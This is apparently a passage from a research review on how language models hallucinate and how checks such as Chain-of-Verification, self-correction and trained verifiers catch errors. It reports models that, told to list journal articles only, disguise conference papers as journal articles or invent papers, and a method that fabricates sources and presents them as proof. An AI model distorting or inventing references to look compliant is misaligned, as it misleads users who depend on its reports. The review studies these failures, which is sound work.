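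The prompt required an author, title, journal, volume, issue number and page range for every record. It allowed no explanation and no empty fields, so a model that could recall only seven suitable articles had no way to indicate this. Niimi tested GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and at medium effort. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so Niimi tested it at its minimal and high settings. Each condition produced 250 records. Twenty students looked them up in Google Scholar, and Niimi then checked their findings.

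The first three rows of the table are Niimi's error categories. The last row is 100% minus those three, and the records it covers may still contain minor errors such as a wrong page number.

| Record | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
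| No such paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(Niimi's own table gives 8.8% for papers invented by GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, but the count of 20 in 250 makes it 8.0%.)

With reasoning on, both models followed the journal-only rule far more often and altered the citation details of more real papers to fit it. For example, Autoformer appeared at the NeurIPS conference, but a model with reasoning on placed it in an IEEE journal and supplied a matching volume, issue number and pages. Both models also invented more papers, although for GPT-5.2 the rise from 20 to 27 could be chance. Of the 57 papers invented with reasoning on, 25 were surveys, perhaps because a title like "a review and outlook" sounds plausible for almost any topic.

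Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest rule-breaking with distortions that are harder to detect. Altered and invented records do increase, but the last row of the table supports a more favourable reading. Turning reasoning on raised the number of real journal articles GPT-5.2 returned from 31 to 163, while altered and invented records rose from 32 to 54.

A model can disguise a conference paper as a journal article only when it tries to follow the rule, and the models seldom tried with reasoning off. Excluding records that openly broke the rule, 51% of GPT-5.2's records were altered or invented with reasoning off, compared with 25% with it on. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 38% at the minimal setting and 34% at the high one. With more reasoning, the total number of false records therefore rose, but a record that looked like a journal article was no less trustworthy, and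 for GPT-5.2 it was more trustworthy.

Reasoning helped users who can use only journal articles, because it produced many more of them. For users who want any real paper with accurate details, the effect depended on the model. On Niimi's second measure, which ignores the journal rule, GPT-5.2 improved from 140 fully accurate records to 166, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 158 to 123.

Automatic checks can miss the altered records. A test that compares only titles, like the one by Xu and colleagues, would pass the false Autoformer record because its title is right. If reasoning leads a model to alter details instead of openly breaking rules, such a test will miss the change.

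Niimi tested significance as though the 250 records in each condition were independent, but they came in 25 lists of ten, and errors tend to cluster within a list. This makes the six-point rises in altered records less certain, but the drop in rule-breaking, at 40 to 62 points, is too large for clustering to matter.

Niimi also suggests that the models distorted facts they had learned. That is plausible for a paper as widely cited as Autoformer, but the study didn't examine their reasoning, so the models may sometimes have recalled the wrong journal. The prompt also gave them no option to decline to answer. Niimi recommends allowing "I don't know" or a fallback answer, but the results can't show how much that would reduce the false records.

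### What would show that reasoning harms factual accuracy

Many researchers suspect a trade-off in which models become better at reasoning and worse at facts. Yu and colleagues define what it would take to establish one. An evaluator makes a single change, such as switching on reasoning, and measures two things before and after it. Let Δ*R* be the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, with higher values better on both scales. The evaluator also decides in advance on δ_R and δ_F, the smallest gain and loss that would matter. Then

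*D* = 1 if Δ*R* > δ_R and Δ*F* < −δ_F, and *D* = 0 otherwise.

A value of 1 means that the change improved reasoning but reduced factual reliability. Everything else has to match, including the model, the questions and the scoring. If the change is a form of training, both versions must start from the same base model.

The evidence must also rule out chance, so the joint uncertainty range for both changes has to lie beyond both margins. As an invented example, suppose that both margins are 2 points and that a model gains 15 points on logic problems but loses 5 on references. The measured changes give *D* = 1. But if the uncertainty range for the loss runs from 1 to 9 points, the true loss could be smaller than the margin, and the result doesn't count as established.

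Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources against this standard, 34 from their survey and 24 from further searches. None met it, even without the requirements for fixed margins and reported uncertainty, so missing statistics alone do not explain the failures.

One study asked a Qwen3 model the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off. Factual accuracy was higher overall with reasoning on, although some right answers became wrong. But the prompts and sampling settings also changed, and the study didn't measure reasoning ability separately. Another study varied the length of the reasoning. Accuracy and hallucination neither rose nor fell steadily with length, partly because the model's willingness to answer also changed.

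Niimi's experiment offers a better comparison than most because it used the same models, prompt and topics throughout. However, following a journal-only rule is not a separate measure of reasoning ability. The result for GPT-5.2 also depends on which factual measure is used, since the numbers of invented papers and fully accurate records both rose.

The absence of a positive result doesn't mean that reasoning is harmless. Yu and colleagues describe it as a finding about how researchers designed and reported their studies. A source can fail the test because it lacked a proper control or a measure of reasoning, even if reasoning did harm. *D* is also narrowly defined. If reasoning made a model's references worse and left its logic unchanged, *D* would be 0, although the user would be worse off.

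The missing experiment for references is fairly simple. An evaluator would take a model whose reasoning can be switched off completely and give it the same requests for references with reasoning on and off, along with logic problems to measure how much its reasoning improves. The prompt should let the model decline, and the evaluator should report how often it does. Otherwise, a model that invents fewer references because it answers fewer requests would look the same as one that remembers more.

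## Asking a language model to check an answer

A prompted check is easy to add because it needs no training data or extra software. In tests on models from 2023, it removed many false statements from answers that consisted of separate facts. It mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it on mathematics and other reasoning questions. Several reported successes there relied on information that no real user would have.

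### Chain-of-Verification

Chain-of-Verification is a prompted check for factual text. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a single model carry out four steps:

1. It drafts an answer. When the user wants politicians born in New York City, the draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
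3. It answers those questions, and replies that Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It revises the draft to fit these replies, which removes both names.

The third step works better if the model's draft is left out of the prompt. A false claim in the draft, such as that Clinton was born in New York, makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake in its reply. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared two versions of the method. In the joint version, the model wrote the questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt. In the factored version, it answered each question in a fresh prompt.

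The method assumes that a model can correctly answer separate questions about facts it gets wrong in a long answer. On questions like the one about politicians, about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. On a harder set of list questions, 22% of the names in the final answers were right when the model wrote open check questions, compared with 19% when it wrote yes-or-no ones. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggested.

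### True and false facts in the revised biographies

The largest test used biographies written by Llama 65B, a model from early 2023. An automatic judge with access to retrieved text scored each biography by the percentage of its facts that were supported. Multiplying the average score by the average number of facts gives a rough count of supported facts per biography, and the remaining facts are unsupported.

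| Method | Score | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with an explicit comparison | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

In the last row, the model used an extra prompt to compare each reply with the draft and note any inconsistency before revising the draft. That version removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about 5% of the supported ones. Hiding the draft added 2.9 points to the score, while the explicit comparison added 7.7.

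The higher score came mostly from leaving things out, since the revised biographies had slightly fewer true facts than the drafts. Deleting facts at random would not have raised the score, so the model was selective about what it left out. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut another model's biographies to ten sentences without checking them, the score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7.

The loss of right answers was greater on the questions about politicians and other professions. With the best version, wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this a relatively small reduction, although more than a third of the right names were lost. A user who wants a complete list might prefer the unchecked draft.

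The check also takes many more requests to the model. With *s* sentences and *f* facts, the version with the explicit comparison needs up to 1 + *s* + 2*f*, which is 43 for a biography of eight sentences and 17 facts. SelfCheckGPT, which draws extra samples and removes whatever they don't support, would need about 37 for the same biography, so comparing the two methods shows more about whether the requests are used well than a comparison with a single draft does. On drafts by GPT-3, Chain-of-Verification scored 68.6 and kept about 6.2 supported facts, while the better of two SelfCheckGPT variants scored 61.7 and kept about 3.9.

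These results are out of date because Llama 65B is far weaker than the 2024 systems, let alone current ones. The method also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Perplexity AI, which searches for its answers, did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a variant that answers the check questions from retrieved documents and flags claims it cannot verify, so the check is partly external.

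### Revising an answer with and without the true one

Reasoning problems are harder to check because a solution can't always be split into facts that a model can examine one by one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used oracle labels. An oracle label is the true answer, used inside a method under test although no real user would have it. In this case it decided when to stop, so the model revised an answer only if the answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways. These are GPT-4's results, in percent:

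| Condition | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| Up to two rounds, with oracle labels | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| One round, without labels | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| Two rounds, without labels | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after revision is

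*A* = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Let *a* be the fraction of questions a model first answers correctly, *f* the fraction of its wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* the fraction of its right answers that revision breaks. With oracle labels, *b* is zero, so revision can't lower the score. Without them, revision raises the score only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *ab*, so a more accurate model needs a higher ratio of *f* to *b*. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, *a* was 0.955, so *f* had to be more than 21 times as large as *b*. Even a reviewer that fixed every mistake would lower the score if it broke 5% of the right answers.

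Using correct-answer labels to decide when a model should try again can make guessing look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. A model that gets another try only when it is wrong could pick one of the other four at random and, if still wrong, one of the remaining three. This would fix half of its errors on average and raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% with labels. Without them, one round of review reduced its score from 75.8% to 38.1%.

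The evidence that self-review does harm is weaker for the best model tested than the paper's title suggests. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo on only 200 questions from each of the two larger benchmarks. With the mildest review prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. Reviewing clearly didn't help, but it may have done no harm for that model and prompt.

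Studies of planning and related problems have found similar results. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, cite Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) on writing plans and Stechly and colleagues (2023) on graph colouring among the studies in which self-correction did not improve results or made them worse. In graph colouring, the model must colour every point in a network so that no two linked points match. The negative result is striking because a few lines of code can check a solution by looking at each link, and people often justify self-checking by saying that it is easier to recognise a mistake than to avoid one.

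### Weak first prompts and unequal effort

A check can also look good because the first prompt was poor. In one earlier experiment, models had to write text using 20 to 30 given words. It wasn't clear from the first prompt that the text had to include all of them, but the review prompt included an instruction to find the missing ones. After the review, coverage of the words rose from 44.0% to 67.0%.

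Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and got a smaller rise, from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that included all of the words. Coverage reached 81.8% with a single request, and applying the original review procedure to these drafts lowered it to 75.1%. The earlier rise had come from stating this requirement during the review, after the first prompt had left it out.

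A third problem is that some comparisons allow one method more responses per question than the other. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5. After two rounds of debate, which took nine responses per question, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%, and doing the same with only three gave 82.5%, so voting could have produced almost all of the gain from debate.

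### Three questions about self-correction

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research on self-correction up to May 2024 and found that many papers disagreed because they were answering different questions. They separate three, each of which needs its own experiment:

| Question | Can the check use outside information? | Must the first answers be the best possible? | What to compare with | What the research showed |
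|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model correct its answers using only its own abilities? | No | Yes | Its first answers | Not in general, but yes on some unusually suitable tasks |
| Can it do so with outside help? | Yes | Yes | Its first answers | Yes, with reliable feedback or large-scale training |
| Are the corrected answers better than those from other methods? | Yes | No | Strong rivals at a similar cost | Unclear |

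A first answer is the "best possible" if the model had access to everything available to the check. If a method searches the web only when correcting, the comparison is unfair, because the model could have searched before it answered. The final answers may still be good, but their improvement over the first ones may come from the search rather than the correction. Testing a system in which one model checks a different model's work can show whether the combination beats other ways of spending the same money, but not whether a model can correct itself.

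Two flaws recur in the favourable studies of prompted checks. Some used the correct answers, known as oracle labels, to decide when to stop or to tell the model its answer was wrong. Others used weak first prompts. In Self-Refine, a widely cited method, some worked examples in the first prompt had the wrong labels, while the correction prompts had suitable instructions. In work on removing harmful content, researchers often didn't ask for harmless text in the first prompt. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major study had shown a model correcting itself through prompts alone, under fair conditions, on general tasks.

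They make an exception for answers that can be split into parts that are easier to check, citing Chain-of-Verification as an example. Checking where one politician was born, for instance, is easier than listing politicians born in a city. They also expect self-correction to work when an answer is easy to check, as in a puzzle that asks the solver to combine four numbers to make 24.

It is hard to tell in advance which tasks a model can check by splitting its answer into parts. A graph colouring can be checked one link at a time, and each check is trivial, yet self-correction failed there. Success seems to depend on whether the model is more reliable on the parts than on the whole. An evaluator can measure this, as Dhuliawala and colleagues did when they compared a model's accuracy on lists (17%) with its accuracy on questions about individual items (70%).

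The survey ends with a checklist. For any study of self-correction, researchers should:

- state which of the three questions they are asking and what information the check can use
- keep true answers out of the method
- report how much labelled data and computation any extra training took
- measure the feedback itself, for example by how often it detects an error, and not only the final score (recommended, not required).

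To show that a model can improve its own best answers, a study must use strong prompts for the first answers. If the model works alone, the check must use the same model and the same information as the first answer. If the model has tools or extra training, the first answer should also benefit from them as far as possible. To show that checking beats other methods, a study must compare it with strong alternatives, such as self-consistency, that use a similar amount of computation.

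Kamoi and colleagues apply similar rules to negative results, which is fair, since a careless test can also make a good method fail. Researchers who report that self-correction doesn't work should say which question they have answered, use strong review prompts, and disclose whether they left out tools that a real user would have.

Chain-of-Verification does fairly well against this list. It used a single model, had no access to the correct answers, and was compared with methods that needed similar amounts of computation. However, it was not compared with a first prompt that asked for only high-confidence facts. Since the method works largely by leaving out doubtful facts, that prompt might have achieved part of the gain in one request.

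### Reasoning models and the self-correction blind spot

A model may fail a self-check because it lacks the knowledge to correct its answer, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. One model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but not when it was in its own reply.

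Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − *I*/*E*,

where *I* is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right answer despite a mistake in its own reply, and *E* the share when the same mistake comes from the user. A model with *E* at 80% and *I* at 20% has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the average was 64.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, from the 2024 generation, had a blind spot of 97% on grade-school problems.

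Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the mistakes in its own reply with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on. Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data. In most of the ordinary training datasets he examined, at least half of the examples contained no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such phrases in one and 170 in the other. With reasoning mode off, adding "Wait" after the mistake raised Qwen3-32B's recovery rate to 79.3% without further training.

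The non-reasoning models often had the ability to correct a mistake and didn't use it, so their failures in 2023 did not show a permanent limit. Showing a model its answer in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it, may be a simple way to get it to correct more mistakes.

That probably helps less than one would expect from the 64.5% figure, though, because most of Tsui's tests used planted mistakes. When he took mistakes that models had actually made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models tend to make mistakes that they can't recognise, wherever those mistakes appear.

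The planted mistakes also create a problem similar to the one with oracle labels. Every answer in these three test sets is wrong, so a model that always changes its answer can only raise its score. In the algebra above, the tests measure *f* but not *b*, so they can't be used to estimate how many right answers adding "Wait" would spoil. This matters in practice because a real user has to add the word without knowing which answers are wrong.

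A reasoning model does much of its checking before it answers, which raises the standard for any further check. An evaluator should compare the checked answer with the model's answer after its normal reasoning, and preferably also with its answer when given the same extra computation to reason for longer. Tsui didn't test whether a separate review prompt still helps.

### Questioning a model about its own references

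A model with no memory of a paper has nothing to check a reference against, which limits prompted checks of reference lists even though such lists can be checked in parts. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Mackey and Kalai, 2023) tried to use this lack of memory to detect invented references. According to an early version of a paper by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the method draws several samples and looks for inconsistent replies to direct and indirect questions about a reference.

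A user can check a reference directly, by asking the model whether the paper exists, or indirectly, by asking several times who wrote it. If the model invented the title, it has no stored authors to recall, so it may give different names each time. The indirect check doesn't rely on the model to say that the paper doesn't exist.

Real papers could also fail a test that compares the author lists a model gives in different samples. In the biomedical study by Topaz and colleagues, models that had identified a real paper still got its author list wrong about half the time, usually after naming the first author correctly. Comparing only the first authors should therefore cause fewer false alarms than comparing whole lists. An invented paper could still pass, because a model may make up the same obvious-sounding authors every time, so agreement between samples doesn't show that a reply is true.

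Xu and colleagues tried the direct approach on 13 models from 2024 and 2025. They took 100 references from their audit of published papers, 50 valid and 50 invalid, and asked each model to classify them one at a time, with web search and step-by-step prompting switched on. Average accuracy was 38%, when guessing would give 50%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Valid references classed correctly | Invalid references classed correctly | Accuracy |
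|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 8 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 27% |

ERNIE had the highest accuracy but would be useless in practice. It rejected 88% of the valid references, so an author with 40 genuine references would get about 35 false alarms. Xu and colleagues report 100% "precision" on invalid references, but that figure is the share of invalid references that ERNIE rejected. Only 50 of the 94 references it rejected were invalid, so its precision was 53%.

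The other scores are too low to take at face value. Random guessing on 100 references would score below 40% only about 2% of the time, yet eight of the 13 models did. If GPT-5 had given a clear verdict every time, it would have accepted 16% of the valid references and 44% of the invalid ones, so reversing all its verdicts would have given 64% accuracy. It seems more likely that many replies contained no readable verdict and counted as errors than that a model with web search was so consistently wrong.

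The references may also have been unusually hard to classify. The team mostly hand-checked references that its software had failed to match, so the valid examples may have included real papers that are difficult to find. The audit's "invalid" class also contained real papers with wrong details, which a model could reasonably call real. Xu and colleagues are right that nobody should rely on a model's verdict alone, but 38% isn't a good estimate of how well models can judge references. A better test would report unreadable replies separately and draw the valid references at random.

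### VeriFact-CoT and simulated evidence

Some methods described as verification don't check anything. *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) presents VeriFact-CoT. Its first steps resemble those of Chain-of-Verification. The model writes an answer with its reasoning, picks out the factual claims and turns them into questions.

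In the next step, the model "simulates" fact-checking. It judges each claim from memory, writes a piece of evidence and produces a plausible, formatted source, which can be a hypothetical web address. The last step inserts these sources into the answer. No step opens a document or searches a database, so the method encourages invented references and then presents them as proof. The paper lists invented sources as a rare failure of this step, but the step is designed to produce sources without looking them up.

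García and colleagues report excellent results, but in the introduction they call them "Our fabricated experimental results". On complex factual questions, they report that accuracy rises from 72% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to 83%, the hallucination rate falls from 25% to 12%, and a score for citation quality rises from 0.45 to 0.75. The word "fabricated" could be a drafting or translation error, or it could be literally true. The paper doesn't give the number of test questions or human raters, which might have helped a reader decide. It was submitted on 6 September 2025, and its listing shows no later version that corrects or explains the phrase.

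These numbers are not evidence that self-verification works. The abstract doesn't mention the problem, so someone who reads only the abstract, or who compiles a literature review from abstracts, could easily count the paper as a success. Readers can check any method presented as verifying citations by looking for a step that brings in information from outside the model. Without one, the sources in the output are still unchecked.

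### Whether step-by-step prompting and checking add up

When the two defences are combined, step-by-step prompting can prevent some errors but make the check less effective at catching the rest. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that step-by-step prompting made hallucinations less frequent but also weakened the signals that detectors use to find them.

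Such signals include the probability the model assigns to its own words and how much its answers vary between samples. A model that answers directly may spread its probability over several answers. If it first writes an argument for one of them, that answer becomes the natural continuation of the text, so the model may assign it a high probability even when the argument is wrong.

For the user, the important figure is the share of all answers that are wrong but pass the check. This share is *e* × *m*, where *e* is the error rate before checking and *m* is the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the check passes. In an invented example, direct answers are wrong 30% of the time and the check passes 40% of those errors, so 12% of all answers are undetected errors. If step-by-step prompting cuts the error rate to 20% but raises the false-acceptance rate to 60%, the share is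 still 12%.

Verifier models and chain-of-thought prompting need testing together as well as separately. An evaluator can run the same questions with neither defence, with each one alone and with both, and report how many errors go undetected and how many right answers are rejected in each case. The judging test by Xu and colleagues can't show how the defences interact, because it used chain-of-thought prompting throughout.

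## Trained verifiers that score and select answers

A prompted check uses a general model without further training, whereas a trained verifier also learns from answers labelled right or wrong. In mathematics, trained verifiers have often picked better answers from a large set than a simple vote would. How much they help depends mostly on the share of wrong answers they accept, which tends to be high when the verifier makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

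### Training on whole answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K together with a method for training verifiers on it. They used models from the GPT-3 family and worked in three steps:

1. They trained a generator, the model that writes solutions, on about 7,500 problems.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and software labelled a solution right if its final answer was correct.
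3. They trained a second model on these roughly 750,000 solutions to predict the probability that a solution is right.

The second model is called an outcome verifier because its labels depend only on the final answer. For each test problem, it scored 100 solutions and selected the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection.

With this method, a 6-billion-parameter generator did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Some of that gain may have come from having 100 attempts instead of one. But the verifier's scores were clearly informative, because when Cobbe and colleagues let the highest-scoring solutions vote on the answer, they got the best result when only the top three to five of the 100 voted.

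Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse clues, because a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions generated per problem up to about 400, then fell. A larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly, and best-of-n selection returns that solution if its score is the highest.

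### Training on single steps

An outcome label marks a solution as correct if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is faulty. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared outcome labels with labels for each step. On GSM8K, both led to similar error rates in the final answer, but sound reasoning required step labels or a verifier that imitated them. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

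For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected step labels on a much larger scale, with 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. The team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current verifier, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each.

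The step verifier predicts a probability *p* that each step is correct. The score for a solution with *m* steps is the product

*s* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ.

When step scores are multiplied, ten steps at 0.98 give a solution a score of 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08, so a single doubtful step can leave a solution with little chance of being selected. Each added step also lowers the score slightly, and a solution with twenty steps at 0.98 scores only 0.67.

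Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems with a model based on GPT-4. The step verifier's top choice was right on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for the most common answer. They repeated the comparison with 100 solutions per problem on recent exams that the model could not have memorised:

| Exam | Problems | Step verifier | Outcome verifier | Most common answer |
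|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

On all three AP exams, the outcome verifier did worse than a plain vote over the same solutions. Adding a verifier can therefore lower accuracy, and comparing the verifier only with a single answer would not reveal this.

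The two verifiers were also trained on different data, which confounds the comparison. To address this, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical solutions, with labels from their large step verifier instead of from humans. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels for every size of training set. However, the researchers graded only the final answers, so the results don't show how often the selected reasoning was sound.

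### Training a verifier to write a critique

The verifiers described so far output only a number. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained one to write a step-by-step critique and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is

*s* = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₖ) / *k*,

where *q* is the probability the verifier gives to "Yes" after each critique and *k* is the number of critiques, usually 32. Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake in any one critique.

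Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the critiques used for training. The team kept only critiques with the right verdict, but a poorly reasoned critique still has a 50% chance of reaching the right verdict by luck. So they also showed Gemini a solution with the correct answer while it wrote the critiques, which made real errors easier to find. The finished verifier, based on the small open model Gemma 2 9B, works without such a reference solution.

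In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. A wrong solution priced the pair at $8 instead of $16. An outcome verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the critique-writing verifier scored it 0.0015.

Best-of-n selection with the new verifier raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. On competition problems, it raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. The verifier also did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted to judge the same solutions, even though Gemini was the more capable model.

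On the competition problems, the new verifier matched an outcome verifier's best-of-32 result with about five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. This doesn't necessarily reduce computation, because the new verifier uses 32 critiques per solution, or about 160 in total, while the outcome verifier processes each of its 32 solutions once.

### How many accepted answers are right

Best-of-n selection always returns an answer, even if every candidate is wrong. A verifier can instead accept or reject each answer. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier passes, and *f* its false-acceptance rate. The share of all answers that it accepts is

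*A* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*,

and the share of accepted answers that are right is

*P* = *at* / *A*.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Coverage, the share of questions that still get an answer after checking, is 66%, and 82% of the accepted answers are right.

If the verifier instead shares many of the model's errors and passes 80% of the wrong answers, it accepts 54 right answers and 32 wrong ones. Only 63% of the accepted answers are then right, barely better than the 60% without a verifier, even though the verifier still accepts 90% of the right answers.

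### Redrawing until an answer passes

When the verifier rejects an answer, the system can ask the model again and repeat this until something passes. The first accepted answer may come on the first draw, the second or any later one, so the chance that it is right is

*at* + (1 − *A*)*at* + (1 − *A*)²*at* + … = *at* / *A* = *P*.

In the first example, accuracy is still 82%, but redrawing lets the system answer all the questions, so it now gets 82% of them right instead of 60%. More attempts can't raise that figure, because each new draw gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, so improving it requires a better model or a better verifier.

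Redrawing can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right if some questions are harder than others. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, or 60% overall. With the same verifier, 82% of the answers accepted on the first draw are right. After redrawing until every question has an accepted answer, 96% are right on the easy half and 56% on the hard half, or 76% overall. The share falls because most easy questions have an answer accepted on the first draw, so the later draws are mainly for hard ones.

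Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming problems. They tested GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 family and several other models. They used the small set of tests that comes with each problem as the verifier, and a larger hidden set to check whether the code was correct. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the visible tests because they contained only whole numbers.

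Weaker models produced more of these false passes, and the rate rose with the number of attempts. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they redrew, because GPT-4o's accuracy was higher than their *P*. The verifiers were tests rather than trained models, but the same arithmetic applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the penalty for accepting a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 and an accepted wrong one loses *c*, accepting answers gives a positive average score only when *c* is less than *P*/(1 − *P*). This limit is 4.5 in the first example above and 1.7 in the second. In their experiments with Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, the best number of attempts was at most five when the penalty was 4, even if computation was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try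 at all.

### Finding one right answer among thousands

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how well selection works with very large sets of answers. They had Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the smallest Llama 3.1 model, answer 128 competition problems up to 10,000 times each. With 100 attempts, at least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.44%. (The paper calls this share "coverage", which is a different use of the word from the one above.)

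The team tried selecting the most common answer, the answer scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to rate responses), and the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. Selection hardly improved, with the largest gain being from 40.50% to 41.41%. A vote can't select a correct answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 samples, and the reward model didn't identify such answers either.

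The 98.44% figure probably overstates what a better verifier could achieve. In the same study, a tiny model that was right on 0.27% of single attempts found a right answer to 57% of problems when given 10,000 attempts at each, which suggests that many of its right answers were lucky guesses. On the easier GSM8K problems, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's solutions with right answers and found sound reasoning in over 90%, so a verifier there would usually have had sound reasoning to recognise. The reward model was also general-purpose, and a verifier trained for mathematics might have done better.

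In theory, the gain from selection depends on how closely the scores follow true quality. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates verifiers whose scores have a given correlation with quality. A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of a perfect verifier's gain when choosing among 4,096 candidates. The simulation assumes that this correlation holds even for the highest scores. Real verifiers can do worse, as Cobbe and colleagues found when selecting from more than 400 solutions.

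### Finding the first wrong step

Best-of-n results depend on the generator as well as the verifier. ProcessBench tests verifiers more directly, by asking them to find the first wrong step in each solution or to report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues summarise the results with an F1 score,

*F*1 = 2*ec* / (*e* + *c*),

where *e* is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier finds the first error and *c* the share of sound solutions that it passes. A verifier that passes everything has an *e* of zero and so scores zero. The table gives *e* and *c* for the easiest and hardest of the four problem sets, and the average F1 over all four.

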